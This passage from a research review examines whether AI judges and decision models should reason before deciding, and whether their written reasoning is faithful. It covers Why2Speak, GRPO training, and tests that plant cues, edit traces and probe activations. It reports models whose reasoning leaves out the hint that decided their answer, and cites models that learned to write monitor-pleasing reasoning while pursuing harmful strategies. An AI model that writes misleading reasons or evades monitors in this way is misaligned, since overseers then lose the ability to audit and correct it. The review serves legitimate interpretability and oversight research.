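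Training turns the budget into a penalty, λ, on each unit of *c*, and favours the mode with the higher expected value of *r* − λ*c*. Suppose λ is 0.04, and *c* is 1 for a direct verdict and 5 for one with reasoning. On a proof, the judge might be right 70% of the time directly and 92% of the time with reasoning. The direct verdict scores 0.70 − 0.04 = 0.66 and the reasoned one 0.92 − 0.20 = 0.72, so the router turns reasoning on. On a factual question with chances of 88% and 89%, the scores are 0.84 and 0.69, so it leaves reasoning off. If the router exceeds its budget during training, λ rises and it uses reasoning in fewer cases.

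The cost of reasoning varies with the material, which makes it hard to stay within a budget. In the training and test sets, it ranged from 3.4 to 11.2 times the cost of a direct verdict. A router trained on cases where reasoning costs little may overspend on cases where it costs more. Zhang and colleagues therefore train RACER for the worst mix of cases within a set distance of the training data. When estimating accuracy, their method gives more weight to cases where the router's choices lead to wrong verdicts, and when estimating cost, it gives more weight to expensive cases. In one test, a version that guarded only against high costs stayed within budget when the material changed, but got fewer verdicts right than the versions without that protection.

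When allowed four times the compute of judging without reasoning, RACER reached 72.2%, 85.8% and 90.0% accuracy with the three sizes of judge, averaged over three benchmarks that it had not trained on. This was 0.6 to 1.1 points better than the best competing router. In a test with the 4B judge, raising the budget from two to three times added 1.2 points, and raising it to four added nothing. On cases like those in its training data, RACER often did better than a judge that always reasoned, with about half the compute, which is possible only because reasoning sometimes turns a right verdict into a wrong one.

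RACER selects cases for reasoning based on whether it makes the verdict more accurate, and these may not be the cases where someone wants to see reasons. A developer auditing the safety verdicts would often find no reasons for them. The router's choice also comes from a neural network, with no explanation.

### More reasoning or none

Two comparisons from autumn 2026 suggest that current judges gain little from more reasoning. In one of them, *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), ten reasoning models marked answers to 600 difficult questions as correct or incorrect. Lowering the reasoning effort from medium to low changed neither their accuracy, which averaged 96.5%, nor their leniency, the share of their errors in which they accepted a wrong answer. Detailed prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it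 by up to 56.1 points.

This was an easy test of judgment, though, because the prompt included the verified answer and the judge only had to decide whether the other answer matched it. On 429 of the 600 questions, all 60 combinations of model, prompt and effort gave the same verdict. The researchers also took the judges' majority verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of the combinations agreed, so the accuracy figure would miss any error that nearly all of them shared. Low effort still involves some reasoning, so the result doesn't show how these models would judge with none.

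An earlier result on harder comparisons was slightly more favourable to reasoning. Feng and colleagues ran the open model gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high reasoning effort and found that its verdicts became more consistent with more effort, although they describe the gain as minor.

Some newer judges, called "decision models", return only a probability for each permitted answer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares two of them, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive language models that reason and return a verdict with an explanation: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All five judged the same 5,003 items from nine sets with human labels. Each item pairs a text with one criterion. The table gives accuracy on four of the sets.

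| Judge | Chemistry answers | Medical chatbot replies | Learners' essays | Whole dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 81.0 | 77.1 | 13.4 | 48.6 |
| Decider | 80.3 | 75.4 | 47.1 | 41.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.8 | 70.4 | 14.1 | 46.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76.1 | 79.6 | 29.8 | 56.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 79.2 | 76.4 | 15.0 | 46.9 |

We compared each decision model with three language models on nine sets, making 27 comparisons per decision model. Jev was significantly better in four and worse in four, while the Decider was better in eight and worse in five. Many of the remaining comparisons were inconclusive, so they don't establish that the judges were equally good. Judging all nine sets cost about six cents with Jev, 29 times as much with Luna and 325 times as much with Gemini. Running the language models at high reasoning effort did not change the overall conclusions.

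These are different models with different training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of writing an explanation. It shows that a judge can often match inexpensive reasoning models without giving any reasons. It also provides another test of the mean, because a decision model's rating can be read either as the most likely level or as the mean rounded to the nearest level. For Jev, the rounded mean was significantly better on four of the seven sets with graded ratings and never significantly worse. For the Decider, it was better on two and worse on two. The two methods also used differently worded questions, which may account for some of these differences.

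Letting a decision model settle the cases it is confident about and passing the others to a language model saves money but adds little accuracy. Even with the confidence threshold chosen in hindsight, the best combination with the inexpensive language models was only 2.7 points better than the best single judge. The language models mostly make the same mistakes as the decision models. Rao and Callison-Burch found that on the errors Jev was most confident about, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. In those cases, a developer paying for a judge that explains itself would mostly get an argument for the same wrong verdict.

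## Deciding whether to speak or stay silent

Unlike a judge model, which must return a verdict on every answer it sees, an assistant that follows a group conversation should usually stay silent and speak only when it can correct a mistake or supply something the group lacks. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) tested whether a model makes this decision better with or without written reasoning. The most accurate version decided without written reasoning, and Mendi and Bent conclude that developers must give up some accuracy to get reasons they can check. However, they had trained that version on the task, and they compared it with reasoning that training had failed to improve.

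### The conversations and the scores

The conversations come from *When2Speak* (Nama, Mendi and colleagues, 2026). GPT-4-turbo wrote about 16,000 group discussions based on questions and answers from Yahoo Answers. Each has two to six human speakers and an AI assistant that should make one to three comments. At each turn, the script contains either a comment from the assistant or a symbol for silence. The model being tested is given the last eight messages and must predict whether the assistant comments or stays silent.

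The assistant speaks at about 13% of these points. Someone has addressed it directly in only 14% of those cases, so the model usually has to recognize without being asked that a comment would help. The correct answers come from a script written by GPT-4-turbo, so a high score means agreement with that script. People in a real meeting might not welcome the same comments.

Two error rates describe how a model fails:

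- The false-intervention rate is the share of points calling for silence at which the model speaks.
- The missed-intervention rate is the share of points calling for a comment at which the model stays silent.

The main score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for speaking and for silence. Plain accuracy would be misleading because silence is so often correct. In a sample of 400 points with 38 opportunities to speak, an assistant that never spoke would be right 90.5% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be 0.475, the average of 0.95 for silence and 0 for speaking.

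Mendi and Bent also report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score for speaking to a randomly chosen point that calls for a comment than to a randomly chosen point that calls for silence. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Unlike macro-F1, AUROC does not change when only the operating point shifts.

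### Reasoning before and after training

The main experiments used Qwen3-8B. Mendi and Bent tested it with its reasoning on and off, first as released and then after training it to output the correct decision with no reasoning.

| Qwen3-8B | Macro-F1 | False-intervention rate | Missed-intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, direct | 0.096 | 0.989 | 0.026 |
| Untrained, with reasoning | 0.536 | 0.232 | 0.579 |
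| Trained on decisions, direct | 0.620 | 0.276 | 0.079 |
| Trained on decisions, with reasoning | 0.367 | 0.624 | 0.237 |

Without training or reasoning, the model spoke at nearly every point. Reasoning made it far more selective, but it did only slightly better than constant silence and missed more than half of the opportunities to speak.

The very low starting score of 0.096 also depends on the prompt. Mendi and Bent told the model that it was an "epistemic facilitator" and should decide whether to intervene. Nama and colleagues prompted the same untrained model to show restraint, and it never spoke, for a macro-F1 of 0.466. Reasoning looks much less valuable when compared with that score than with 0.096.

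The missed-intervention rates in the table are all consistent with a sample of 400 points in which the model should have spoken at 38 and stayed silent at 362. Assuming that split, the trained direct version caught 35 opportunities and spoke wrongly 100 times, while the untrained version with reasoning caught 16 and spoke wrongly 84 times. The first was right on 297 points and the second on 294.

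Reasoning therefore barely reduced plain accuracy, but it led the model to miss 19 more of the 38 opportunities to comment, a difference far too large to be chance. The direct version made 16 more false interventions, which might be chance. Whether the direct version is better for users depends on how much a missed comment matters compared with an unwanted one, and macro-F1 fixes that comparison by giving both classes equal weight.

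### Larger models and smaller samples

Mendi and Bent also tested several other models. Untrained Qwen3-30B scored 0.104 when answering directly and 0.494 with reasoning. Nemotron-3-Nano, from a different family, scored 0.074 and 0.420. Both models' results were similar to those of the smaller Qwen model.

After training on decisions alone, Qwen3-30B scored 0.713 when deciding directly and 0.562 with reasoning, up from 0.494 with reasoning before training. Training on decisions seems to have helped both modes in this larger model, though it helped direct decisions much more. Mendi and Bent instead present the result as another case of training that harms reasoning. The results come from only 200 points, so the gain with reasoning could be chance.

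OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 had no training on the task.

| Model | Macro-F1 | False-intervention rate | Missed-intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct | 0.462 | 0.065 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o, with reasoning | 0.501 | 0.060 | 0.938 |
| GPT-5.1, direct | 0.436 | 0.473 | 0.312 |
| GPT-5.1, with reasoning | 0.288 | 0.732 | 0.188 |

According to the paper, these rows use the same 400 points as the main experiments, but the scores don't match a sample of that size. The missed-intervention rates are all multiples of one sixteenth, and the other scores fit a sample of about 200. With 16 opportunities, GPT-4o's missed-intervention rate fell from 1.000 to 0.938 because it caught one opportunity instead of none. That one case accounts for most of its rise in macro-F1.

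Reasoning changed GPT-5.1's results much more. With reasoning, the model caught 13 opportunities instead of 11 but made about 47 more false interventions. Reasoning made GPT-5.1 more likely to speak and the untrained Qwen models less likely to. In the privacy tests, reasoning also made some models share more and others share less.

### Two kinds of training on examples

Mendi and Bent tried to produce a version that reasoned first and still decided as well as the direct one. The simplest method, training on decisions alone, failed in Qwen3-8B. Each training example showed a conversation followed immediately by the correct decision, so the model was not trained to use reasoning to reach that decision. With reasoning switched back on, its macro-F1 was 0.367, well below its score of 0.536 before training. Prompting it to reason, or starting its reasoning for it, lowered performance further.

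The second method kept the reasoning in the training examples. The untrained model wrote a reasoning trace for each conversation, and the researchers kept only the traces that ended in the correct decision. They then trained the model to predict the decision that followed each trace, but not the trace itself. The trained model still reasoned in about 99% of cases, but its decisions did not improve.

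The selection of examples explains much of this. Suppose the group has accepted a wrong deadline, and the model always reasons that the conversation is flowing well and stays silent. None of its reasoning traces ends in the correct decision to speak, so the conversation never enters the training set, and the model is trained only on cases it can already solve.

Mendi and Bent could have kept the difficult cases by giving the model the correct answer and asking for a trace that leads to it. They rejected this because the reasons would then only justify an answer the model had already been given, which they wanted an auditable model to avoid.

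Mendi and Bent also varied the share of training examples that called for a comment. Macro-F1 was 0.455 when the share was 13%, 0.372 at 38% and 0.357 at 50%. AUROC hardly changed between the untrained model (0.637) and the 50% mixture (0.66, with a 95% interval of 0.58 to 0.74). A model trained on many examples that call for a comment speaks too often, even if it separates the cases as well as before. They attribute the whole decline to the mismatch between the training and test shares. But macro-F1 also fell from 0.536 to 0.455 when the two shares matched, so the mismatch cannot be the only cause.

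### Why eight identical mistakes teach nothing

Reinforcement learning avoids the need for written examples, because the model learns from its own attempts. Mendi and Bent used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training reasoning models. For each conversation, the model makes eight attempts. A correct decision earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. GRPO then compares each attempt with the others in its group:

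advantage = (reward of this attempt − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. The size of the update is proportional to the size of the advantage.

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Mean reward | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
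|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none occurred | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none occurred |

When all eight attempts are wrong, every reward is 0 and so is the mean, so the rewards give GRPO no basis for making any attempt less likely. The formula gives 0 divided by 0, and *SCOPE-RL* (2026) describes the usual convention of setting the advantage to zero. The advantage is also zero when all eight are right, but then the model has nothing to correct. Some versions of GRPO also penalise the model for drifting from its starting point. As *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out, that penalty is the only thing that still affects the model when the rewards are identical, and it carries no information about the right answer.

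*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, for yes-or-no rewards, the strength of the whole group's update is proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards. With *k* correct attempts out of 8, the standard deviation is √(k(8 − k))/8, which is 0.5 for an even split, 0.33 for one correct attempt and 0 for none.

Confident mistakes are therefore the hardest to correct. If the model decides correctly with probability *p*, all eight attempts get the same reward with probability

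p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸.

At *p* = 0.5, this is less than 1%. At *p* = 0.02, it is 85%. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports the same figure for a coding model at its worst point in training. A model that wrongly stays silent in 98% of its attempts would learn from that conversation in only about one of every seven groups.

A method that compares attempts across conversations would avoid this problem. If the average reward over all conversations were 0.7, eight wrong attempts would each fall 0.7 below it, and training would make their shared decision less likely and the only other option more likely. Mendi and Bent suggest methods of this kind but did not test them. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes another remedy, which is to replace groups that have identical rewards with new ones. This makes training more efficient, but the model still learns nothing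 from a conversation on which it is always wrong.

### More signal without better decisions

The quality of Qwen3-8B's reasoned decisions changed little after training with GRPO. Macro-F1 was 0.536 before training, 0.520 after training with a reward for accuracy, and 0.549 with an added reward for relying on the reasoning. AUROC stayed between 0.62 and 0.64.

In about 15 of every 16 groups in the original runs, all the attempts received the same reward. To get more varied rewards within each group, Mendi and Bent made the model's attempts more random, doubled the group size to 16 and trained for 250 rounds instead of 150. Rewards were then identical in only about 3 of every 16 groups, but macro-F1 still levelled off in the same range.

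This makes the missing signal a less convincing explanation for the failure. If identical rewards were the main obstacle, removing most of them should have helped. Perhaps the remaining three in 16 were the confident mistakes that mattered most, or the model could not find better reasons for this task. The test could also easily have missed a modest improvement, because the researchers tracked progress on only 60 held-out points, which would contain about eight opportunities at the usual rate.

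Another run kept the reasoning but used a reward that penalised missed opportunities more than false interventions. The model's missed-intervention rate fell to 0.158, but its false-intervention rate rose to 0.790. The trained direct version had lower rates of both errors, at 0.079 and 0.276. Mendi and Bent give no AUROC for that version, but this comparison helps fill the gap. Speaking more readily did not bring the reasoning version close to the direct version's rates, so the direct version must also have been better at telling when to intervene.

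### Auditing the reasoning trace

The loss of accuracy might be acceptable if the trace showed how the model reached its decision. Mendi and Bent first looked for the point at which the decision formed. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the model's decision from the numbers it computes internally.

Before the model began reasoning, the probe predicted its decision with an AUROC of 0.664, barely better than the 0.631 of a classifier that used only the words of the conversation. The probe's AUROC stayed near that level through three-quarters of the trace and reached 0.976 at the end. In the trained direct version, a probe already predicted the decision almost perfectly (0.997) at the end of the prompt.

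The reasoning version therefore does not seem to settle on an answer and then justify it. But the sharp rise at the end may occur only because the model has just written its conclusion, and a probe there could be detecting the words "I should stay silent" in the trace. The early probes avoid this problem, although they used conversations shortened to three lines. In full conversations, the researchers found some sign of the decision before reasoning began.

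Next, they changed the trace and let the model decide again. Cutting it off halfway changed 27.7% of decisions, and replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Nearly all the changes were towards speaking, as would happen if any disruption returned the model to its tendency to speak at every point. The missing half may therefore not have mattered in every case where cutting the trace changed the decision. The difference between the two tests is a fairer measure of what the reasoning contributes. Keeping the first half of the real trace preserved 12.6 percentage points more decisions than filler did, so the content had a real but modest influence.

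The same confusion spoiled the attempt to reward faithful reasoning. A correct decision earned 1 point, plus 0.3 if completing the trace gave a different decision from cutting it short. A model could earn the bonus if its decision depended on whether a trace was present, whatever the trace contained. The measured influence of the content was 0.126 before training. It was 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063 in three runs with the bonus, and 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110 in three runs without it. Results varied more between runs with the same reward than between the two rewards, so comparing a single run of each could have favored either one.

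Mendi and Bent trained two versions with the faithfulness bonus, using different ways of removing the reasoning. They audited the version that scored 0.500, not the one that scored 0.549.

Finally, the researchers compared the reasons in the trace with the type of comment each conversation called for, such as correcting a fact or defining a concept. GPT-5 sorted the stated reasons into five types. The reasons matched the intended type in 37.8% of cases for the untrained model, 42.5% after GRPO with the accuracy reward and 47.4% with the faithfulness bonus. Reasons of the right type could still be unfaithful, and the labels are unreliable. Two people who sorted 120 of the traces agreed on only 38.3% of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.21.

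Other common measures failed because the task has only two answers, speaking and staying silent, and speaking is rare. A probe that always predicts silence looks accurate, so the researchers relied on AUROC. Some faithfulness tests measure how much each reasoning step raises the probability of the final answer. They could not detect any contribution here because the model gave its decision a probability close to 1 whether the reasoning was good, damaged or absent.

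### When both versions are trained

The main comparison is between a direct version that had learned from the dataset's correct answers and a reasoning version that had not. Reasoning helped before training. Direct decisions were better afterwards, but neither of the methods used to train the reasoning version taught it much about its confident mistakes. The experiments show that direct decisions are easier to train with these methods, but not that a well-trained model would decide worse if it wrote reasons first.

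In *Speak or Stay Silent*, Bhagtani, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained both versions on a similar task, predicting at each pause in a conversation whether a given participant would speak next. In one test, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on scripts from the television series *Friends*. One version was trained on decisions alone, and the other on a one-sentence reason followed by the decision. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the reasons after seeing the correct answer, so the reasons covered the hard cases that Mendi and Bent's method left out.

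The reasons raised accuracy from 63.6% to 70.8%. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on speaking and on silence, rose much less, from 66.6% to 68.5%. Taken together, the two scores imply a large shift towards silence:

| Trained on | Correct when the participant should speak | Correct when the participant should stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions alone | about 81% | about 52% |
| Reasons, then decisions | about 57% | about 80% |

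Silence was the right answer in about 60% of cases, so the shift toward silence raised plain accuracy. The gain in balanced accuracy could be due to chance, because the test had only about 900 cases. Still, there is no sign of the overall loss that Mendi and Bent found. But the reasoning version missed many more chances to speak, as did untrained Qwen3-8B when it reasoned.

The explanations may not show auditors why the model made its decisions. The model learned to imitate explanations that another model had written to fit a known answer, and Bhagtani and colleagues did not test whether those explanations influenced its decisions. They also used only one model and one dataset for this comparison. The answer key is debatable too, since three people who judged 360 of the *Friends* cases had balanced accuracies of 60% to 66%, no better than the trained models, and often disagreed with one another.

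Differences in direct training can matter as much as whether a model reasons. Nama and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on decisions from *When2Speak*, and it scored 0.739 on 21,687 test points, compared with Mendi and Bent's 0.620 on 400. Its false-intervention rate was 0.036, but it missed about half of the opportunities to speak. When they applied GRPO to a similar direct model, Llama-3.1-8B, its missed-intervention rate fell from 0.521 to 0.186, but its false-intervention rate rose from 0.044 to 0.227 and its macro-F1 fell from 0.740 to 0.673. GRPO mostly changed how readily that model spoke, even though there was no reasoning to preserve.

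### Moderating content under a written policy

Companies that moderate online content face a similar choice between trained classifiers and models that reason. A classifier learns from labelled examples and returns a decision. A reasoning model, such as the gpt-oss-safeguard models OpenAI released in October 2025, works from a policy written by the developer. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the model reasons about whether a message, or another model's output, breaks that policy. The developer can read the full reasoning.

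OpenAI trained these models to reason from policies in general, and this improved their accuracy. In OpenAI's own test, which counted a case as correct only if the model got all of several policies right, the larger version scored 46.3%. The model it was based on, gpt-oss-120b, scored 32.5%, and GPT-5 with reasoning scored 43.2%.

Even so, OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better, though it gives no figures. As in *Why2Speak*, besides not reasoning, the direct system has the advantage of having been trained on many correct decisions for the same task.

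A reasoning model can be worth using despite its lower accuracy. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* notes that changing a policy usually means retraining a traditional classifier, and collecting the training examples takes time. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the developer edits the policy instead of retraining the model.

For its own services, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content needs a closer look and an internal reasoning model called Safety Reasoner to assess it, sometimes after the user has received a response. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning trace may contain invented content, including rules that do not match the policy the developer supplied. It did not train this reasoning directly, partly to keep it useful for monitoring.

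## Whether the written reasons are the real ones

A developer who gives up accuracy for written reasons wants a record of what produced each decision. A readable trace may not be that record, as OpenAI's warning about invented policy rules shows. Nobody can compare the trace with the model's true reasons directly, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. They introduce a known influence on the decision and check whether it appears in the trace, change the trace and check whether the decision changes, or look for the decision inside the model before it starts writing.

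### Planting a cue

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, add cues to multiple-choice questions. A model first answers a question without the cue, writing out its reasoning. It then gets the same question with an added line, such as one stating that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. The researchers keep only the questions on which the model switches to the suggested answer. A judge model then reads the new reasoning and decides whether it attributes the switch to the cue, which requires more than repeating the line about the professor.

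In one case, the model correctly named the Mississippian culture as the one once known as the temple-mound builders, but switched to the Hohokam when given a cue that a professor had chosen that answer. A faithful trace gives respect for the professor's choice as the reason for the switch, even though Mississippian seems the best fit. An unfaithful trace omits the professor and justifies the answer by associating the Hohokam with the temple-mound builders.

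The table shows how often the reasoning acknowledged the cue, as a percentage of the switched answers.

| Cue | Qwen's QwQ-32B | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best model not trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47 | 68 | 59 | 13 |
| A black square beside the right answer in every example | 17 | 35 | 25 | 3 |
| A long argument for one answer | 16 | 47 | 34 | 2 |
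| An answer inserted as if the model had given it | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model as R1, mentioned the professor only 7% of the time. Training in reasoning therefore seems to make traces more likely to mention a cue, though the rate depends heavily on the cue. Hardly any traces from any model mentioned it when the cue was a user asking "Are you sure?" Some traces may have left out the cue because it didn't affect the answer, since models change 1% to 5% of their answers for unrelated reasons, while the cues changed roughly 10% to 30%. This could account for a few of the switches.

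*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) describes a similar test, with hints that gave away an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) reports that in this test Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. R1's scores of 39% and 59% don't conflict, because they come from different cues and different judging.

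Which text the reader can see also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that misleading hints had influenced, from 12 open reasoning models. The model acknowledged the hint only in its thinking in 55.4% of cases, only in its visible answer in 0.5%, in both in about 32%, and in neither in 11.8%. Someone who could read the thinking would therefore find the hint acknowledged in about 88% of cases, and someone who saw only the answer in about 33%. Users of Claude and of OpenAI's models get at most a summary of the thinking, so their position is closer to that of someone who sees only the answer.

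Training can make written reasoning a less accurate account of how a model reached its answer. Chua and Evans had GPT-4o score pairs of responses as a stand-in for the reward models that developers use, and it strongly preferred responses that didn't mention the cue. A response that explains a wrong answer by deferring to a professor looks worse than one that argues for the answer confidently. Barez and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues in which models rewarded for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor learned to write such reasoning while still carrying out harmful strategies. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reports reduced monitorability, meaning that the model's reasoning is less useful for detecting what it is doing.

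A perfect score on this test would show only that the model reports one planted influence. The rest of the trace could still have no connection to the answer.

### Changing the reasoning

In a second test, the researcher lets the model write its reasoning, deletes or alters some of it, and has the model answer again from the edited text. If the answer never changes, the model probably didn't need the reasoning to reach it.

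Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tried this on five small models without special training in reasoning. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from its premises, whether some social behaviour is acceptable, and whether a statement about sports is plausible. For each model and task, the researchers took 50 correct answers. In one test they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, and in another they rewrote it to include a mistake that implied the opposite answer.

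Removing the reasoning changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The largest change was in Gemma 2 9B's answers about sports, where 52% changed. Inserting a mistake into the reasoning usually changed more answers than removing it. On anachronisms, it changed over half of every model's answers, although the models' own reasoning had improved their accuracy on that task by only about one percentage point on average.

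So a model may not need reasons to answer correctly, but it may still follow wrong ones once they are written. Gemini's error about housemates could have arisen this way. The experiment differs in that the researchers planted the mistakes. Models may be less likely to make such mistakes themselves, or more likely to recover from their own.

Neither kind of edit is easy to interpret. Barez and colleagues point out that a model can often reach an answer by several routes. It may be able both to recall that √144 is 12 and to calculate it, so deleting the step "144 = 12 × 12" doesn't change the answer, even if the step contributed the first time. An edit that does change the answer may have done so only because the damaged text is unlike anything the model would write. Mendi and Bent found this problem in *Why2Speak*, where nearly any disruption made the model more likely to speak.

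### Reading the answer before the reasoning

The third test, which Mendi and Bent also used, looks for the answer with a probe of the model's internal numbers, or activations. Cox and colleagues recorded these at the last point before the reasoning began. From 500 training questions for each task, they calculated

w = (mean activations when the final answer was yes) − (mean activations when it was no).

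They then scored 500 new questions by how closely each one's activations aligned with *w*. The table compares the AUROC of these scores (0.5 is chance) with the effect of reasoning on accuracy, averaged over the five models.

| Task | Average change in accuracy with CoT (points) | AUROC before the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | +1.2 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Social behaviour | −0.2 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
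| Sports | +9.4 | 0.81 to 0.96 |
| Logic | +9.7 | 0.69 to 0.88 |

Judging social behaviour is the task most like a privacy decision. On that task, the probe could predict nearly every final answer before the model wrote anything, and the reasoning made almost no difference to accuracy. In logic, the answer was much harder to predict in advance, which suggests that the models worked more of it out as they wrote. As in logic, the decision of *Why2Speak*'s reasoning model was barely predictable at the start.

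On Sports, a probe could largely predict the final answer, yet reasoning improved all five models by 7 to 11 points. A high probe score can therefore be misleading, because a probe can be right about most questions and still miss the ones on which the reasoning changes the answer.

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also notes that a probe tests only whether information is present in the activations, not whether the model uses it. To test whether the model used it, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of *w* to the activations while the model wrote. This changed answers more often than adding an equally large vector in an unrelated direction. In one example, the model normally stated a true premise about Lionel Messi and answered correctly. After the change, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and gave the answer that premise supports.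 In other cases, the premises stayed true but the model gave an answer that didn't follow from them.

These results show that a model can produce an argument to fit an answer, but they are weaker evidence that it normally does. The push continued while the model wrote its final answer, so the push may have partly affected the answer directly. The direction *w* also seems to represent general concepts, such as "impossible", rather than a chosen answer. A model might notice that something in a sentence is impossible and then reason from that, so its reasoning would be more than a justification. All five models are small, and the push rarely changed answers on the one reasoning model the researchers tried.

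### When an explanation leaves something out

Barez and colleagues conclude from evidence of this kind that chain of thought alone is not enough to explain a model's decisions. They set four conditions for a faithful explanation:

- Causal relevance: the steps matter to the answer. If a step could be replaced by its opposite without changing the answer, it fails.
- Causal dependence: the answer comes from the stated reasoning and not from some other source, such as a hint.
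- Completeness: the explanation includes every factor that was critical to the answer.
- Soundness: the reasoning meets the relevant standards, such as logic or law.

Soundness is an odd condition to include, because a model that reasons badly could still report its reasoning accurately. Barez and colleagues admit that soundness is not a strict requirement, but then call all four conditions necessary.

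Some failures leave a written trace that looks sound. In a problem about a triangle, a model may miscalculate one side as 16 and later use the correct length, 13, without mentioning the change. Similarly, Llama 3.1 stated a wrong rule for a list of numbers and then gave the right answer. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found that it combines ordinary calculation with a kind of lookup table for sums of nearby numbers. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying.

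Barez and colleagues suspect that the written reasons can differ from the real ones partly because of how language models work. A model computes many things in parallel, while a written trace is a single sequence of text, so it can follow at most one of the routes that led to the answer. Most of the direct evidence for this comes from smaller models.

They also found that 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers about chain of thought had methods or safety arguments that would fail if the traces were unfaithful. The share was 14 of 35 in medical AI and three of 13 in law and finance. GPT-4o did most of the sorting from excerpts, so the overall figure is an estimate.

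*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a reply to an earlier version of the paper, argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. In the Hohokam answer, for example, the professor's opinion could have changed what the model wrote about the Hohokam, and those statements could then have decided the answer. The hint would have affected the answer through the trace without being mentioned in it.

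This is a good objection to treating every unmentioned cue as proof that the written reasoning had no effect on the answer. Barez and colleagues accept part of it, saying that a trace need not report every internal computation and noting other researchers' warning that cue tests can exaggerate unfaithfulness. The objection is less reassuring to an auditor, who would read some claims about mound builders and never learn that a professor's name had decided the answer. If the missing factor were a user's nationality or a phrase planted by an attacker, it would be what the auditor most needed to know.

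### What a loss of accuracy proves

If asking for reasons lowers a model's accuracy, something about explaining first must have influenced its decisions. Suppose a model gets 88 of 100 requests right when it decides directly and 84 when it explains first. If explaining had no effect, the model would make the same 100 decisions both times, apart from random variation. At least four decisions must have changed. More may have changed, with some newly correct decisions offsetting newly wrong ones, as happened in the HALDETECT test.

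The loss in accuracy does not show which part of the procedure caused it. The decisions might have changed because of the content of the reasons, the instruction to give them, the switch into a reasoning mode, or the extra distance between the question and the answer. Zheng and colleagues' models lost accuracy even after reciting sonnets, which gave no reasons for their answers.

An explanation can influence a decision and still be false or incomplete. The false claim about the Hohokam may well have led directly to the wrong answer, but the model wrote it because of the professor. In the example with 100 requests, the loss in accuracy also doesn't show why the model made the 96 or fewer decisions that stayed the same. The reasons it gave for those might be accurate, or they might be arguments for answers it had already reached.

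Auditing a model through the reasons it writes before deciding involves a trade-off. Those reasons can show a step the decision depended on only if they affect the decision, and only then can mistakes in them lower accuracy.

Flemings and colleagues claim both that written reasoning is often unfaithful and that wrong statements in it carry through to the final judgment. In their strongest forms, these claims cannot both be true of the same trace. If the sentence about housemates only justified a decision Gemini had already made to share the contacts, it did not cause the error. If it did cause the error, the trace showed a real step in the decision.

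Weaker forms of the claims could both be true. The sentence might have tipped the decision while the trace left out why Gemini compared housemates with parents and close friends rather than another group. Or some traces might be justifications while others contain errors that carry through to the decision. The 20 traces can't settle this, because the researchers didn't alter any of them. The loss of accuracy they report, if it is real, gives the second claim some support.

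Deleting the sentence about housemates could have a different effect from replacing it with its opposite. If Gemini still shared the contacts after the deletion but withheld them after the replacement, the text could change its decision, but Gemini could have made the mistake without that sentence. Cox and colleagues' results suggest that this pattern could be common. If neither edit changed the decision, the error analysis would describe Gemini's justifications, and we would learn little from it about Gemini's decisions.

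### Explaining the model and explaining the user

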